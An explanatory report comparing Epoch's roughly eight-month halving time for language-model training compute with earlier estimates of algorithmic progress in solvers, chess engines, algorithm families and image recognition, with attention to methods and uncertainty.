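# Earlier estimates of AI algorithmic efficiency compared with Epoch's eight-month figure for language models

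## What is measured, and how Epoch reached eight months

Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a method needs to reach a stated level of performance. If a new route-planning program finds equally good routes with a tenth of the computation, its algorithm is ten times as efficient as the old one, whatever machine it runs on. Researchers have measured this progress in equation solvers, game programs, image classifiers and language models, mostly to find out how much of computers' current ability came from better methods and how much from more and faster chips.

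In March 2024 Epoch, a research organisation that studies trends in AI and is now called Epoch AI, estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. Earlier studies of other fields had reported halving times ranging from several years down to about nine months for the compute that image recognition needs. For programs that learn by trial and error, the reported halving time was 5 to 18 months for the amount of practice needed. These studies used quite different procedures, so comparing their figures requires looking first at the units and then at how Epoch reached its own figure.

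### Units

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of decimal numbers. For a language model, a rule of thumb gives the total as C ≈ 6ND, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

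The halving time is the time in which better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result by half. Many papers call the same number the doubling time of efficiency. A halving time of T months means that efficiency grows by a factor of 2^(12/T) each year:

| Halving time (months) | Gain per year | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8× | about 33,000× |
| 9 | 2.5× | about 10,000× |
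| 16 | 1.7× | about 180× |
| 24 | 1.4× | 32× |

The bottom row is the Moore's law rate, a doubling every two years, which these studies use as their measure of hardware progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the same conversions, comparing 2.83× a year for language models with 32× in a decade for chips. Because the gains compound, a one-month change in T when it is near eight months changes the ten-year total by a factor of three or more.

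Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference year. If a laboratory trains with ten times as many FLOP as before and its algorithms are four times as efficient, its effective compute is forty times as large. This lets us measure the gains from better algorithms and bigger machines in the same unit.

Epoch's study measures performance by perplexity, the oldest common metric for language models, on which lower scores are better. The model processes text it did not see in training and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss, L, is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct next token, and perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

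### The data and the equation

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, gathered perplexity scores for some 400 models from about 200 papers, and scored 25 models themselves. The test texts were WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, drawn from Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank, all standard benchmarks. The method needs each model's score, publication date, parameter count and training set size, which were available for about 231 models published between 2012 and 2023. For the main analysis, the researchers kept at most three models per paper because near-copies of one model would make the result look more certain than it is. This limit removed roughly 50 more models.

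They could not simply watch compute fall over time at a constant score. Models got bigger, training sets grew and methods improved all at once. So they fitted an equation that tries to pull these apart. It starts from the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022 and which relates a model's loss to its size and its training data:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

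E is the loss that no model could remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the data grow. Ho and colleagues added calendar time. In their version each year of progress acts as if the model, or the data set, had become larger by a constant percentage:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha_{param}}}\,e^{-\alpha_{year}(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta_{data}}}\,e^{-\beta_{year}(Y-Y_0)}$$

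Here Y is the publication date and Y₀ is a reference year. The equation no longer includes E because the data were too noisy to estimate it precisely. A and B have separate values for each of the three test texts, but the exponents and yearly terms are the same for all of them.

The researchers chose the equation above from 15 candidates. They tried each with six strengths of a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero, for a total of 90 specifications. Some equations allowed progress only in model size or only in data. One gave transformers, the network design behind most current language models, their own exponents, and others let the exponents change over time. The researchers compared the specifications using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits the equation to every model but one, predicts the missing one, and repeats this for each model in turn. The chosen equation had a mean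 squared error of 0.0486. An equation with two more parameters reached 0.0485, but the researchers preferred the simpler one, which also yields a single rate of progress for all three texts.

Equations with no yearly improvement did clearly worse, at 0.063 or more. This is decent evidence that something besides model size and data lowered perplexity over the decade. It is much weaker evidence about the form of the trend, because most of the equations with a yearly term predict about equally well.

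### From coefficients to months

The eight-month figure follows from four fitted coefficients, so readers can check it by hand. The March 2024 paper gives their rounded values as 0.068 for α_param, 0.004 for α_year, 0.040 for β_data and 0.036 for β_year.

Take data first. A year of progress shrinks the data term by about 3.5%, which sounds like very little. But the term responds so weakly to data that one would need about 2.5 times as much text to shrink it by the same amount. The time in which progress is worth a doubling of the data is

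$$T_D = \ln 2 \times \frac{0.040}{0.036} \approx 0.77 \text{ years, or } 9.2 \text{ months.}$$

For model size the same formula gives

$$T_N = \ln 2 \times \frac{0.068}{0.004} \approx 11.8 \text{ years.}$$

Since compute is proportional to N times D, the two growth rates add, and so do the reciprocals of the doubling times:

$$\frac{1}{T_C} = \frac{1}{T_N} + \frac{1}{T_D}, \qquad T_C \approx 8.7 \text{ months.}$$

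Ho and colleagues report a median of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3. This differs from 8.7 because the coefficients are printed to only three decimals and the reported figure is the median of 100 bootstraps, which are refits of the equation to random resamples of the data. Pooling the ten best specifications gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6. "About eight months" is between the two medians.

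Each doubling time is a ratio of two small, uncertain numbers, so small changes in either can shift it considerably. Changing β_data from 0.040 to 0.030, well within its interval, lowers the data figure from 9.2 months to 6.9. The fitted exponents are also far below the values of around 0.3 that Hoffmann and colleagues estimated for transformers, and nearer to an older estimate of 0.048 by Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI. Ho and colleagues suspect that this is due to the range of their data, since about 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where the Hoffmann and Kaplan scaling laws have similar slopes. They warn against using the coefficients to plan a training run.

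The estimated split, which attributes nearly all of the gains from twelve years of research to data and almost none to model size, is too uncertain to take literally. Neither yearly coefficient is statistically significant alone. The 95% interval runs from −0.058 to 0.032 for α_year and from −0.002 to 0.080 for β_year, so both include zero. The combined rate is significant because the two errors offset each other. Either the size term or the data term can account for a yearly fall in perplexity, and the scores are barely enough to distinguish between them, so when one coefficient comes out high in a resample, the other comes out low. The two coefficients summed to more than zero in 95.2% of 1,000 bootstraps.

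In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), the study's lead author recalls that small changes to the fitting procedure sometimes reassigned most of the gain from data to model size, while the overall rate for compute stayed "a lot more stable".

### The conference version

The numbers above come from the March 2024 preprint. *Algorithmic progress in language models* was published later that year at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, with revised figures. The abstract still gives eight months, but the preferred equation now gives 6.1 months (90% interval 3.3 to 11.3), and the pooled estimate is 7.5 months.

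The coefficients changed because the researchers rechecked the data and corrected errors, and because they changed the pooling. The old top ten were pairings of an equation with a penalty strength, so one equation could count several times. The new pool includes each equation once, at its best penalty, which represents disagreement between equations more fairly. The new coefficients are −0.001 and 0.083 for model size, and 0.038 and 0.030 for data. By the same hand calculation, they give about 6.6 months, with model-size efficiency falling very slightly from year to year.

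Both versions include variants of the preferred equation as robustness checks. Their medians, in months:

| Variant | March 2024 | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| Pooled across specifications | 7.8 | 7.5 |
| With a term for vocabulary size | 8.0 | 5.5 |
| With an irreducible loss E | 8.8 | 5.4 |
| Allowing for correlation within papers | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Data as tokens seen, unknown repeats dropped | 3.5 | 3.0 |
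| Data as tokens seen, unknown repeats set to one pass | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Same, with diminishing returns to repeats | 9.2 | 5.8 |

Every entry fell in the published version, where all variants of the preferred equation give about six months or less. Only the pooled estimate keeps the headline figure near eight. The "tokens seen" rows concern models trained on the same text many times, in some papers 100 to 1,000 times. The estimate depends heavily on whether each repeat counts as new data. When unknown repeat counts are set to one pass, the published fit shows no statistically significant progress (its interval runs from −7.3 to 20.2 months). Ho and colleagues doubt that variant, with good reason, because a model learns less from repeated text than from fresh text.

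Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of around 2 to 22 months in the conference abstract, whereas the preprint's abstract gave a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The interval widened partly because the conference abstract quotes the pooled estimate's range instead of the preferred equation's. A footnote compares the old and new ranges. The preferred equation's range went from 4.5–14.3 to 2.4–14.8 months, and the pooled estimate's went from 1.5–17.6 to 0.9–24.6 months. The slow end of that last range just reaches the Moore's law rate of 24 months. The researchers say they are sceptical of the extremely short times at the fast end.

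Epoch AI's 2026 retrospective restates the result as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×. This converts to a halving time of 7.6 months, with a range of 2 to about 20 months. Eight months is therefore a fair central estimate, but a very uncertain one. The retrospective also mentions a bug that the economist Parker Whitfill found in the study's code, which did not change the numbers much.

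### What the figure leaves out and what it mixes in

The study covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes post-training, which is any later work to make the model more useful, such as fine-tuning or teaching it to reason step by step before answering. It also excludes inference, which is running the finished model. The researchers left out models that look up stored text, had parts removed, or learned from a larger model's output, because these probably scale differently.

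FLOP are a narrow measure. Gundlach and colleagues point to FlashAttention, which saves time and energy on the chip without changing the number of operations, and to techniques that mainly keep training runs from failing. This measure counts neither as algorithmic efficiency.

The figure also includes improvements that many readers would not call algorithmic, mainly better training text. If a 2022 model needs less data than a 2016 model because someone cleaned the data, the equation counts the saving as progress in data efficiency, and Ho and colleagues say that their model cannot separate the two. They cite an experiment that suggests how large the effect could be. Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to a training set of fixed size cut a model's WikiText perplexity from 8.27 to 5.59. They estimate that a year of algorithmic progress lowers perplexity by around 10%, so the better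 text had the same effect as between three and four years of progress.

Changes in how people test models also affect measured progress. Splitting words into pieces lowered perplexity by about 30% in one otherwise unchanged network, and undoing some formatting quirks in WikiText-103 lowered it by about 10%. A rough calculation in the paper suggests that longer context, which lets a model see more of the preceding text, may have reduced loss each year by 10 to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did, though the researchers are inclined to count this as an algorithmic gain too. They argue more generally that testing practices cannot plausibly have drifted by 10% every year. That seems right for steady drift but is less reassuring about one-off jumps, and they concede that the switch to word pieces may exaggerate progress from about the time of OpenAI's first GPT model onwards.

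The equation multiplies N and D by a constant factor each year, which implies that a new method saves the same fraction of compute in a tiny model as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues tested exponents that change over time and found little effect, but they caution that some innovations may help only at large scale. The equation also treats every laboratory as equally skilled at any given date. Whitfill has argued that this assumption could bias the estimate substantially in either direction. Ho calls the point "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

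The most quoted total is also an extrapolation. Ho and colleagues write that algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times more compute, a figure that matches a halving time of 7.5 months over nine years. They did not observe a gain of even 10,000× between any two models in their data. Gundlach and colleagues give the 22,000 figure for 2012 to 2023, but a halving time of eight months over those eleven years would give more than 90,000.

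### The claim about other fields

The March 2024 preprint includes a chart of halving times across computing, from linear programming (finding the best plan under a set of linear constraints) to computer chess. The researchers write that in most of these fields, better algorithms have often been worth a doubling of compute every one to two years. They judge their own result to be "comparable to, and perhaps on the faster end of" earlier estimates, and they conclude that language modelling is among the fastest-advancing fields, alongside computer vision and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). Epoch AI's public summary, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, makes the stronger claim that the rate exceeds that of "other software domains".

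The conference paper no longer has the chart or the sentence about the faster end, though it still calls the field unusually fast-moving and notes that the estimate falls within the ranges for vision and reinforcement learning. This report tests the preprint's version of the claim against the older studies. The preprint says that from 2012 to 2023 better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed result about as fast in language modelling as in other fields where anyone had measured such progress, and perhaps faster than in most.

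## Classical software, from Grace's 2013 review to solver comparisons

Most of the older evidence on algorithmic efficiency comes from programs for well-defined problems, such as planning production or playing chess. Grace (2013) gathered the readily available evidence in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and called the result "a collection of first glances". MIRI defined algorithmic progress as better performance from a fixed amount of hardware when it announced the report. Calculating a halving time requires the reverse, the amount of computation needed for a fixed level of performance. Converting one into the other is easy when performance is just the time a program takes to finish, but hard, and sometimes impossible, when performance is a rating or an error rate.

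### Grace's six domains

Chess and Go count as one domain, game playing, but have separate rows here. The halving times are conversions from her figures.

| Domain | Progress | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| SAT solvers | 5–15% less time a year in her summary, 12–29% in her detailed results | 4–14 years, or 2–5 years |
| Chess | about 50 Elo points a year, roughly half from hardware | depends on what a doubling of speed is worth |
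| Go | about one stone a year, roughly half from hardware | same difficulty |
| Factoring | record grows by 5.5 digits a year | none |
| Physics simulations | software gains about equal to hardware gains | about 2 years, if hardware doubled every 2 years |
| Mixed integer programming | speed doubles roughly every year | about 12 months |
| Machine learning | accuracy only | none |

SAT, or Boolean satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. Solvers compete regularly on published problems, and Grace compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The times fell by an average of 35% over two years, or 19% per year. For randomly generated problems, the yearly reduction ranged from 12% for the easier ones to 29% for the harder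 ones. It is unclear how she got from these results to the 5–15% in her summary, and the detailed results seem the better guide. But they cover only four years, and progress was almost three times as fast in the second two years as in the first two. Harder industrial and handcrafted problems also improved faster, by 24% a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds, compared with 9% for those that had taken less than one second.

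For most of the other domains, Grace had no results from old and new programs running on the same machine. She instead subtracted a rough estimate of hardware's contribution from total progress, assuming that programs ran on the best machines of their day. In chess, this requires knowing how many Elo points a faster computer adds. (Elo is a rating scale on which the gap between two players predicts how often the stronger one wins.) The estimates she found for a doubling of processor speed ranged from 30 points or fewer to about 60. If software supplied half of the 50 points a year, its 25 points were equivalent to doubling compute every 29 months at 60 points per doubling, or every 14 months at 30. The conversion therefore depends on how many points a doubling adds, which nobody had established precisely. The same problem arises in Go, where ratings are measured in stones (the handicap a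 weaker player receives) and faster hardware helps less as programs get stronger.

Grace's even split may also overstate software's share. *The Importance of (Exponentially More)* (2022) attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power.

Progress in factoring, which means splitting a large number into primes, is hard to convert for another reason. The record rose from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the processor time used to set each record also rose about ten-thousand-fold after 1990. The conversion would require knowing how long each year's method takes on a number of the same size. Grace had even less information for machine learning. For example, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences went from 90% accuracy in 1992 to 93.2% in 2008, but Grace had no record of the computation used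 to achieve either score.

Grace judged that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware to progress in many of these areas. If hardware doubles every two years, that is a halving time of two to four years.

She warned that even this might be too fast, because people tend to report on problems where progress has been impressive. Her chart of physics simulations came from a document arguing for more support for them. According to the same document, better algorithms sped up one family of magnetic spin simulations ten-million-fold between 1970 and 1995, equivalent to halving the running time every 13 months. Mixed integer programming, the fastest entry in her summary, had also attracted attention because of its speedups. Grace trusted competitions more than retrospectives, and problems chosen early more than those chosen after they had improved.

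### Old programs on new machines

Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) avoided the subtraction by swapping hardware in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three solvers from 2016 and 2019 on a 1999 computer with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and three solvers from 1996 to 2003 on a 2019 Xeon server. Each solver had 900 seconds for each of 200 problems.

The new solvers on the old machine solved 77, 98 and 106 problems, and the old solvers on the new machine solved 71, 76 and 93. Each team solved 124 problems if we count every problem that at least one member solved. The old solvers solved 37 to 73 problems each on the old machine, and the new solvers solved 188 to 195 each on the new machine. Fichte and colleagues conclude that algorithms mattered at least as much as hardware, which is fair for this set of problems, but they caution that other problems or solvers might give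 a different result.

The test counts problems solved, so it doesn't give a halving time directly, but a hardware speedup allows a rough estimate. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) found that a 2019 desktop ran old optimisation software about 20 times as fast as an 870 MHz Pentium III. If SAT software also improved by a factor of 20 over 20 years, its halving time was between four and five years, near the slow end of Grace's detailed results.

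Koch and colleagues studied linear programming and mixed integer programming, in which some variables, such as a number of trucks, must be whole numbers. They ran commercial solvers from about 2001 and about 2020 on the same modern machine and, for each problem, compared the fastest old solver with the fastest new one. The new solvers were about nine times as fast on linear programs and 50 times as fast on mixed integer ones. Over 20 years, solving time therefore halved about every 76 months for linear programs and every 42 months for mixed integer ones. Hardware gave a 20-fold speedup, which is a doubling about every 55 months. This is much slower than Moore's law, mainly because the hardware test used old solvers that cannot use several processor cores. The new solvers could use up to eight cores, so part of the gain that Koch and colleagues credit to algorithms comes from software that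 makes use of newer chips.

### Thirteen months or forty-two

The yearly doubling in Grace's table is based on data from Robert Bixby, who helped develop two of the leading commercial solvers, CPLEX and Gurobi. His results imply a doubling about every 13 months. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a longer run of his results, with a 780,000-fold speedup between 1991 and 2015, which implies a doubling time of just under 15 months. Koch's doubling time for the same kind of problem is about three times as long.

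Koch and colleagues review several direct comparisons between CPLEX versions, and these help explain the gap. The halving times are again conversions, with 20 years assumed for the last four rows.

| Test | Speedup | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| CPLEX 1997 to 2002, all problems | 12× | 17 |
| Same, problems that took the old version over 27 hours | 528× | 7 |
| CPLEX 2002 to 2012, all problems | 4.7× | 54 |
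| Same, hardest problems | up to 79× | 19 |
| CPLEX 1991 to 2007, first version against last | 68× | 32 |
| Best solvers, 2001 to 2020, problems both could solve | 50× | 42 |
| MIPLIB 2017 problems, one-hour limit | 37× | 46 |
| Same, 24-hour limit | 335× | 29 |
| Same, 24-hour limit, unfinished problems count as 100 times the limit | 8,125× | 18 |

Timing explains some of the difference between Bixby's and Koch's estimates. Progress seems to have been much faster around 2000 than in the decade after, and Bixby's data include the 1990s while Koch's start in 2001. But the two CPLEX tests used different sets of problems, and the later one understates the improvement because the old version ran out of time on 732 of 2,928 problems.

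The difficulty of the problems matters at least as much. Restricting either CPLEX test to the hardest problems cuts the halving time by more than half. Koch's 50-fold figure reflects easier problems, since it covers only the 105 out of 339 that both old and new solvers could finish within a day. Many of the remaining problems were infeasible for the old solvers but are routine for the new ones. In MIPLIB 2017, a standard benchmark collection, the old solvers failed on 149 of the 240 problems, and the new ones needed an average of 104 seconds for those.

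When the old program never finished a problem, a common method is to score it as if it had finished at the time limit, sometimes with a penalty multiplier. A longer limit or a bigger penalty then makes the speedup look larger. Koch and colleagues point out that they could inflate it almost without bound this way, so they kept the solvable problems separate. Even their most extreme scoring gives 18 months, so generous treatment of timeouts is not enough on its own to get from Koch's data to Bixby's rate.

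The 1991 to 2007 row conflicts most with the 13-month figure. It comes from a direct test of the same versions of CPLEX by the optimisation researcher Andrea Lodi, apparently on the problem collection that Bixby used. A halving every 13 months over those 16 years would be a speedup of about 28,000, but Lodi found 68. Bixby's chart shows the gain from each version to the next. If every step used the same problems, the same time limit and a geometric mean, multiplying these gains would give exactly the same result as comparing the first version with the last. So the 400-fold discrepancy probably comes from which problems were included in each step and how unfinished ones were counted. Lodi's number is surely too low, because the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within the time limit, which caps the measured gain on the rest. The true average is somewhere between the two figures,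 but these results don't show where.

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) notes that Gurobi's chief executive designed the benchmark and did the analysis, and so had a reason to show large gains. It also argues that time limits made the early solvers look better than they were, which would make his estimate conservative.

Progress has continued since. As of 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors, but *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes growing use of them for linear programs. It puts the total speedup for mixed integer problems since the early 2000s, including gains from hardware, at three to six orders of magnitude. Koch's combined figure of 1,000 is at the bottom of that range.

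### A survey of algorithm families

In 2010 a council of scientists advising the US president wrote that gains from algorithms had "vastly exceeded" those from faster processors in many areas. Its evidence was a single production-planning model, which better algorithms alone made 43,000 times as fast to solve between 1988 and 2003. The economist Neil Thompson and Yash Sherry recount this in *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an early draft of a study that set out to replace such examples with a systematic count.

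The published version of *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Thompson and Sherry, 2021) used 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers to trace 113 families of algorithms, each made up of all the known exact methods for one problem. About half the families had barely improved since their first algorithm, but 14% had improved by more than 1,000% a year. These large gains typically came from switching from a method whose running time grows extremely fast as the input gets larger to one whose running time grows moderately.

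They did not time any programs. They recorded how the number of steps in the worst case grows with the size of the input, n. If an old method needs about nᵃ steps and a new one about nᵇ, the speedup is

$$\frac{n^a}{n^b} = n^{a-b}$$

Going from n³ to n² makes the computation a thousand times as fast for a thousand items and a million times as fast for a million items. The same discovery therefore has a different yearly rate for each input size:

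| Input size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year | Halving time at the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| One thousand | 18% | 6% | 12 years |
| One million | 30% | 15% | 5 years |
| One billion | 43% | 28% | 2.8 years |

A smaller exponent can also make almost no practical difference. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and for decades researchers assumed that no method could do fundamentally better than about n² steps. In October 2026, Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted that assumption in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which simplifies and strengthens a proof by an internal Anthropic model and lowers the exponent to 1.9992. But for a million numbers the speedup is 1,000,000^0.0008, or about 1%, and the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ entries before the new method took half as many steps.

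That calculation ignores constant factors, such as a new method needing ten times as many steps of each kind. Thompson and Sherry could check this in 65% of the families, and found that including the constants hardly changed their results. A bigger worry is that an algorithm with a better worst-case guarantee can be slower in practice. The ellipsoid method solves linear programs with a theoretical guarantee that the dual simplex method lacks, yet according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has performed satisfactorily, and the practical gains came from dual simplex. Thompson and Sherry's count would include the ellipsoid method as an improvement but omit most of the gains from dual simplex. It also leaves out approximate methods, which include much of machine learning.

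### Chess, and software that fits bigger computers

Programmers write chess engines for the computers they have, so a modern engine may beat an older one partly because it suits modern hardware. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed two matches to separate this adaptation from general improvement. In the first, the old engine plays on its original hardware, and the tester finds how little compute the new engine needs to beat it. In the second, the new engine plays on modern hardware, and the tester finds how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. Each match gives a ratio of the old engine's compute to the new engine's. If the second ratio is much larger than the first, a good part of the progress was adaptation.

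Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran a version of the second match using 2013 and 2021 releases of the engine Stockfish. The older release needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one, which implies a halving time of 19 months. Computers of similar price became about eight times as fast over the same period, enough to close 30 to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list, which leaves 50 to 70% for software. The games were very short, and the test does not count the compute used to train the small neural network with which the newer release evaluates positions.

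An older comparison instead found that hardware contributed more than software. brainwagon's blog post *Are improvements in computer chess due mostly to hardware or software?* reports tests of the chess engine Crafty by its author, in which 15 years of software work added 360 Elo points on the same machine. He estimated that each doubling of speed added about 80 points, so the period's thousandfold increase in hardware speed was worth about 800. By the same conversion as before, Crafty's software had a halving time of about 40 months.

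The SAT experiment includes a clear example of what Christiano had in mind. Of the new solvers, MapleSat, which won the 2019 SAT Race, solved the most problems on the modern server (195) and the fewest on the Pentium (77). Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that heavy tuning for modern hardware contributed. Koch ran his comparison entirely on a modern machine, so its 50-fold gain includes any benefit from adapting solvers to modern hardware. Similarly, some efficiency gains in neural networks depend on the scale of training.

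### Against the eight-month figure

No doubling time averaged over a whole set of solver problems or chess games is as short as eight months. Bixby's 13 months is the shortest, and it may be too short. Ho and colleagues gave a range of one to two years per doubling for most fields, which looks generous for classical software. Bixby's data and the Stockfish test fit that range, but SAT solvers, linear programming and the typical algorithm family all improved more slowly.

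This supports the claim that language modelling has moved unusually fast, though less firmly than the central numbers suggest. The pooled range in the conference version of the language study, about 2 to 22 months, also includes Bixby's 13 months and Stockfish's 19. Rates like eight months also occur in older software if one counts only problems that were hard at the start, as with the 528-fold gain on problems that took CPLEX more than 27 hours. Grace's warning about selection also applies, since researchers measured progress in language models after it had become impressive.

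The solver results cannot be used to check the eight-month figure, because they measure the computation needed to run a program rather than to train one. The solvers from 2001 and 2020 were also compared on exactly the same problems, whereas the text used to train language models has changed, and Epoch AI now thinks that better data might account for most of the progress in AI software.

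## Retraining tests and OpenAI's sixteen-month estimate

For neural networks, the closest equivalent to timing old and new solvers on the same problems is to train an old design and a new one to the same score and count the operations each needs. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI did this for image recognition in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, and found that the compute needed halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. That is half as fast as Epoch's estimate for language models, but the paper also reports a translation result in which the compute needed halved more often than every eight months.

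### The AlexNet test

The target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Hernandez and Brown used ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured top-5 accuracy, the share of photographs whose correct label is among the network's five best guesses. Their own copy of AlexNet reached 79.1%.

They compared it with 15 later networks, mostly using public code and its suggested settings. For each network, they recorded how many epochs (passes through the 1.28 million training images) it needed to match AlexNet, and calculated

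$$\text{compute} = \text{FLOP per image} \times \text{images per epoch} \times \text{epochs}$$

These networks each set a new record for the lowest compute:

| Network | Year | Epochs | Billion FLOP per image | Gain over AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 90 | 0.77 | 1× |
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 8 | 2.00 | 4.3× |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 | 0.57 | 11× |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 24 | 0.14 | 21× |
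| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 20 | 0.14 | 25× |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 4 | 0.39 | 44× |

The number of images cancels out, so the last gain is (90 × 0.77) / (4 × 0.39) ≈ 44. GoogLeNet uses more compute per image than AlexNet but needs far fewer training passes. The ShuffleNets save compute mostly by using less per image.

A 44-fold gain is about 5.5 halvings. Over seven years, that is one every 15 months or so, which Hernandez and Brown report as 16. (Their results table lists the period as six years, which would give 13.)

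The result depends on some small choices, the biggest of which involves the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. The standard recipe cuts it to a tenth every 30 epochs, and many networks reached AlexNet's level at exactly epoch 31, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown replaced the steps with a smooth decline, which often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of 2 to 4 without meaningfully changing final accuracy. AlexNet kept its original steps, so the change favoured the newer networks. If the 44-fold gain were two to four times smaller, the halving time would be 19 to 24 months. The real effect on the sixteen-month estimate is probably smaller, because the figures for EfficientNet came from its developers.

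AlexNet's training run was also longer than it needed to be. It had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 epochs, and stopping there would have reduced the gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. This would change the estimate only slightly, since a 30-fold gain over seven years still means the required compute halved every 17 months.

Hernandez and Brown nonetheless think that 44 is too low, mainly because the count starts with AlexNet and so leaves out the compute that AlexNet itself saved compared with scaling up the methods of 2011. They suggest that new capabilities of this kind might represent a gain of 100-fold or more. For example, they guess that scaling up an early game-playing network to the level of AlphaGo, the first program to beat a top professional at Go, could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. In its public summary of the paper, OpenAI writes that such breakthroughs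 may make a totally infeasible computation possible, though still expensive. Epoch's fitted equation can include some of these gains, because it extrapolates how much compute an old method would have needed to reach a new score. This is one reason to expect a fit to show faster progress than a retraining test.

Their other reasons are smaller. Developers tuned the later networks for final accuracy, not for reaching AlexNet's level quickly, and the copy of AlexNet probably started from better initial values than the original. On the other hand, the count covers only the final training run, so it leaves out the compute used by the automated search that helped design EfficientNet.

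### Faster results in translation and games

The paper includes five more comparisons, each between just two systems:

| Task | Older and newer system | Gain | Period | Reported halving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, higher target | ResNet-50, EfficientNet | 10× | 4 years | 17 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, transformer | 61× | 3 years | 6 months |
| English–French translation | GNMT, transformer | 9× | 1 year | 4 months |
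| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8× | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 (a video game) | OpenAI Five, its retrained version | 5× | 2 months | 25 days |

Google's Seq2Seq translation system of 2014 took about 4.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train. The full training run of the basic 2017 transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, and it matched Seq2Seq about 20% of the way through, so the gain is

$$\frac{4.0 \times 10^{19}}{0.20 \times 3.3 \times 10^{18}} \approx 61.$$

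A language result published four years before Epoch's study already showed faster progress than Epoch's eight-month figure. But it is weak evidence of a trend because it has only two points, and the second is the transformer, one of the most important inventions in the field. Anyone who measured from just after the transformer would have found a much slower rate.

The game results are weaker still. Hernandez and Brown warn that they reflect the work of single research groups over short periods. The original Dota system also had to keep adapting to rule changes, while its replacement did not have to.

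### How much the target matters

A halving time measured at one level of performance may not hold at another. ResNet-50, an influential design from 2015, reaches much higher accuracy than AlexNet but is only 2.2 times as efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy. VGG-11, which is also more accurate than AlexNet, needs more compute than AlexNet to reach that level. Measuring efficiency at a low accuracy target captures little of the benefit of methods that mainly help networks reach high accuracy.

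Hernandez and Brown checked this by raising the target to ResNet-50's top-5 accuracy of 92.9%, and reported a halving time of 17 months. It is unclear how they got 17, since a tenfold gain in four years implies about 14, but both numbers are close to the AlexNet result of 16.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, found more variation. Their measure is top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's best guess, and their estimated halving times fall as the target rises:

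| Target (top-1 accuracy) | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 |
| 70% | 7.5 |
| 80% | 6.7 |
| 84% | 5.4 |
| 88% | 0.7 |

The last row shows what happens near the limit of older methods. If no amount of compute would get an old network to 88%, the calculated saving is infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that the choice of target can change the answer by a factor of ten, and they offer this as one reason why their main ImageNet estimate, nine months, is shorter than OpenAI's 16. Their table doesn't support that explanation very well. AlexNet's top-1 accuracy is about 63%, and they still get nearly eight months at that level, so most of the difference must come from something else.

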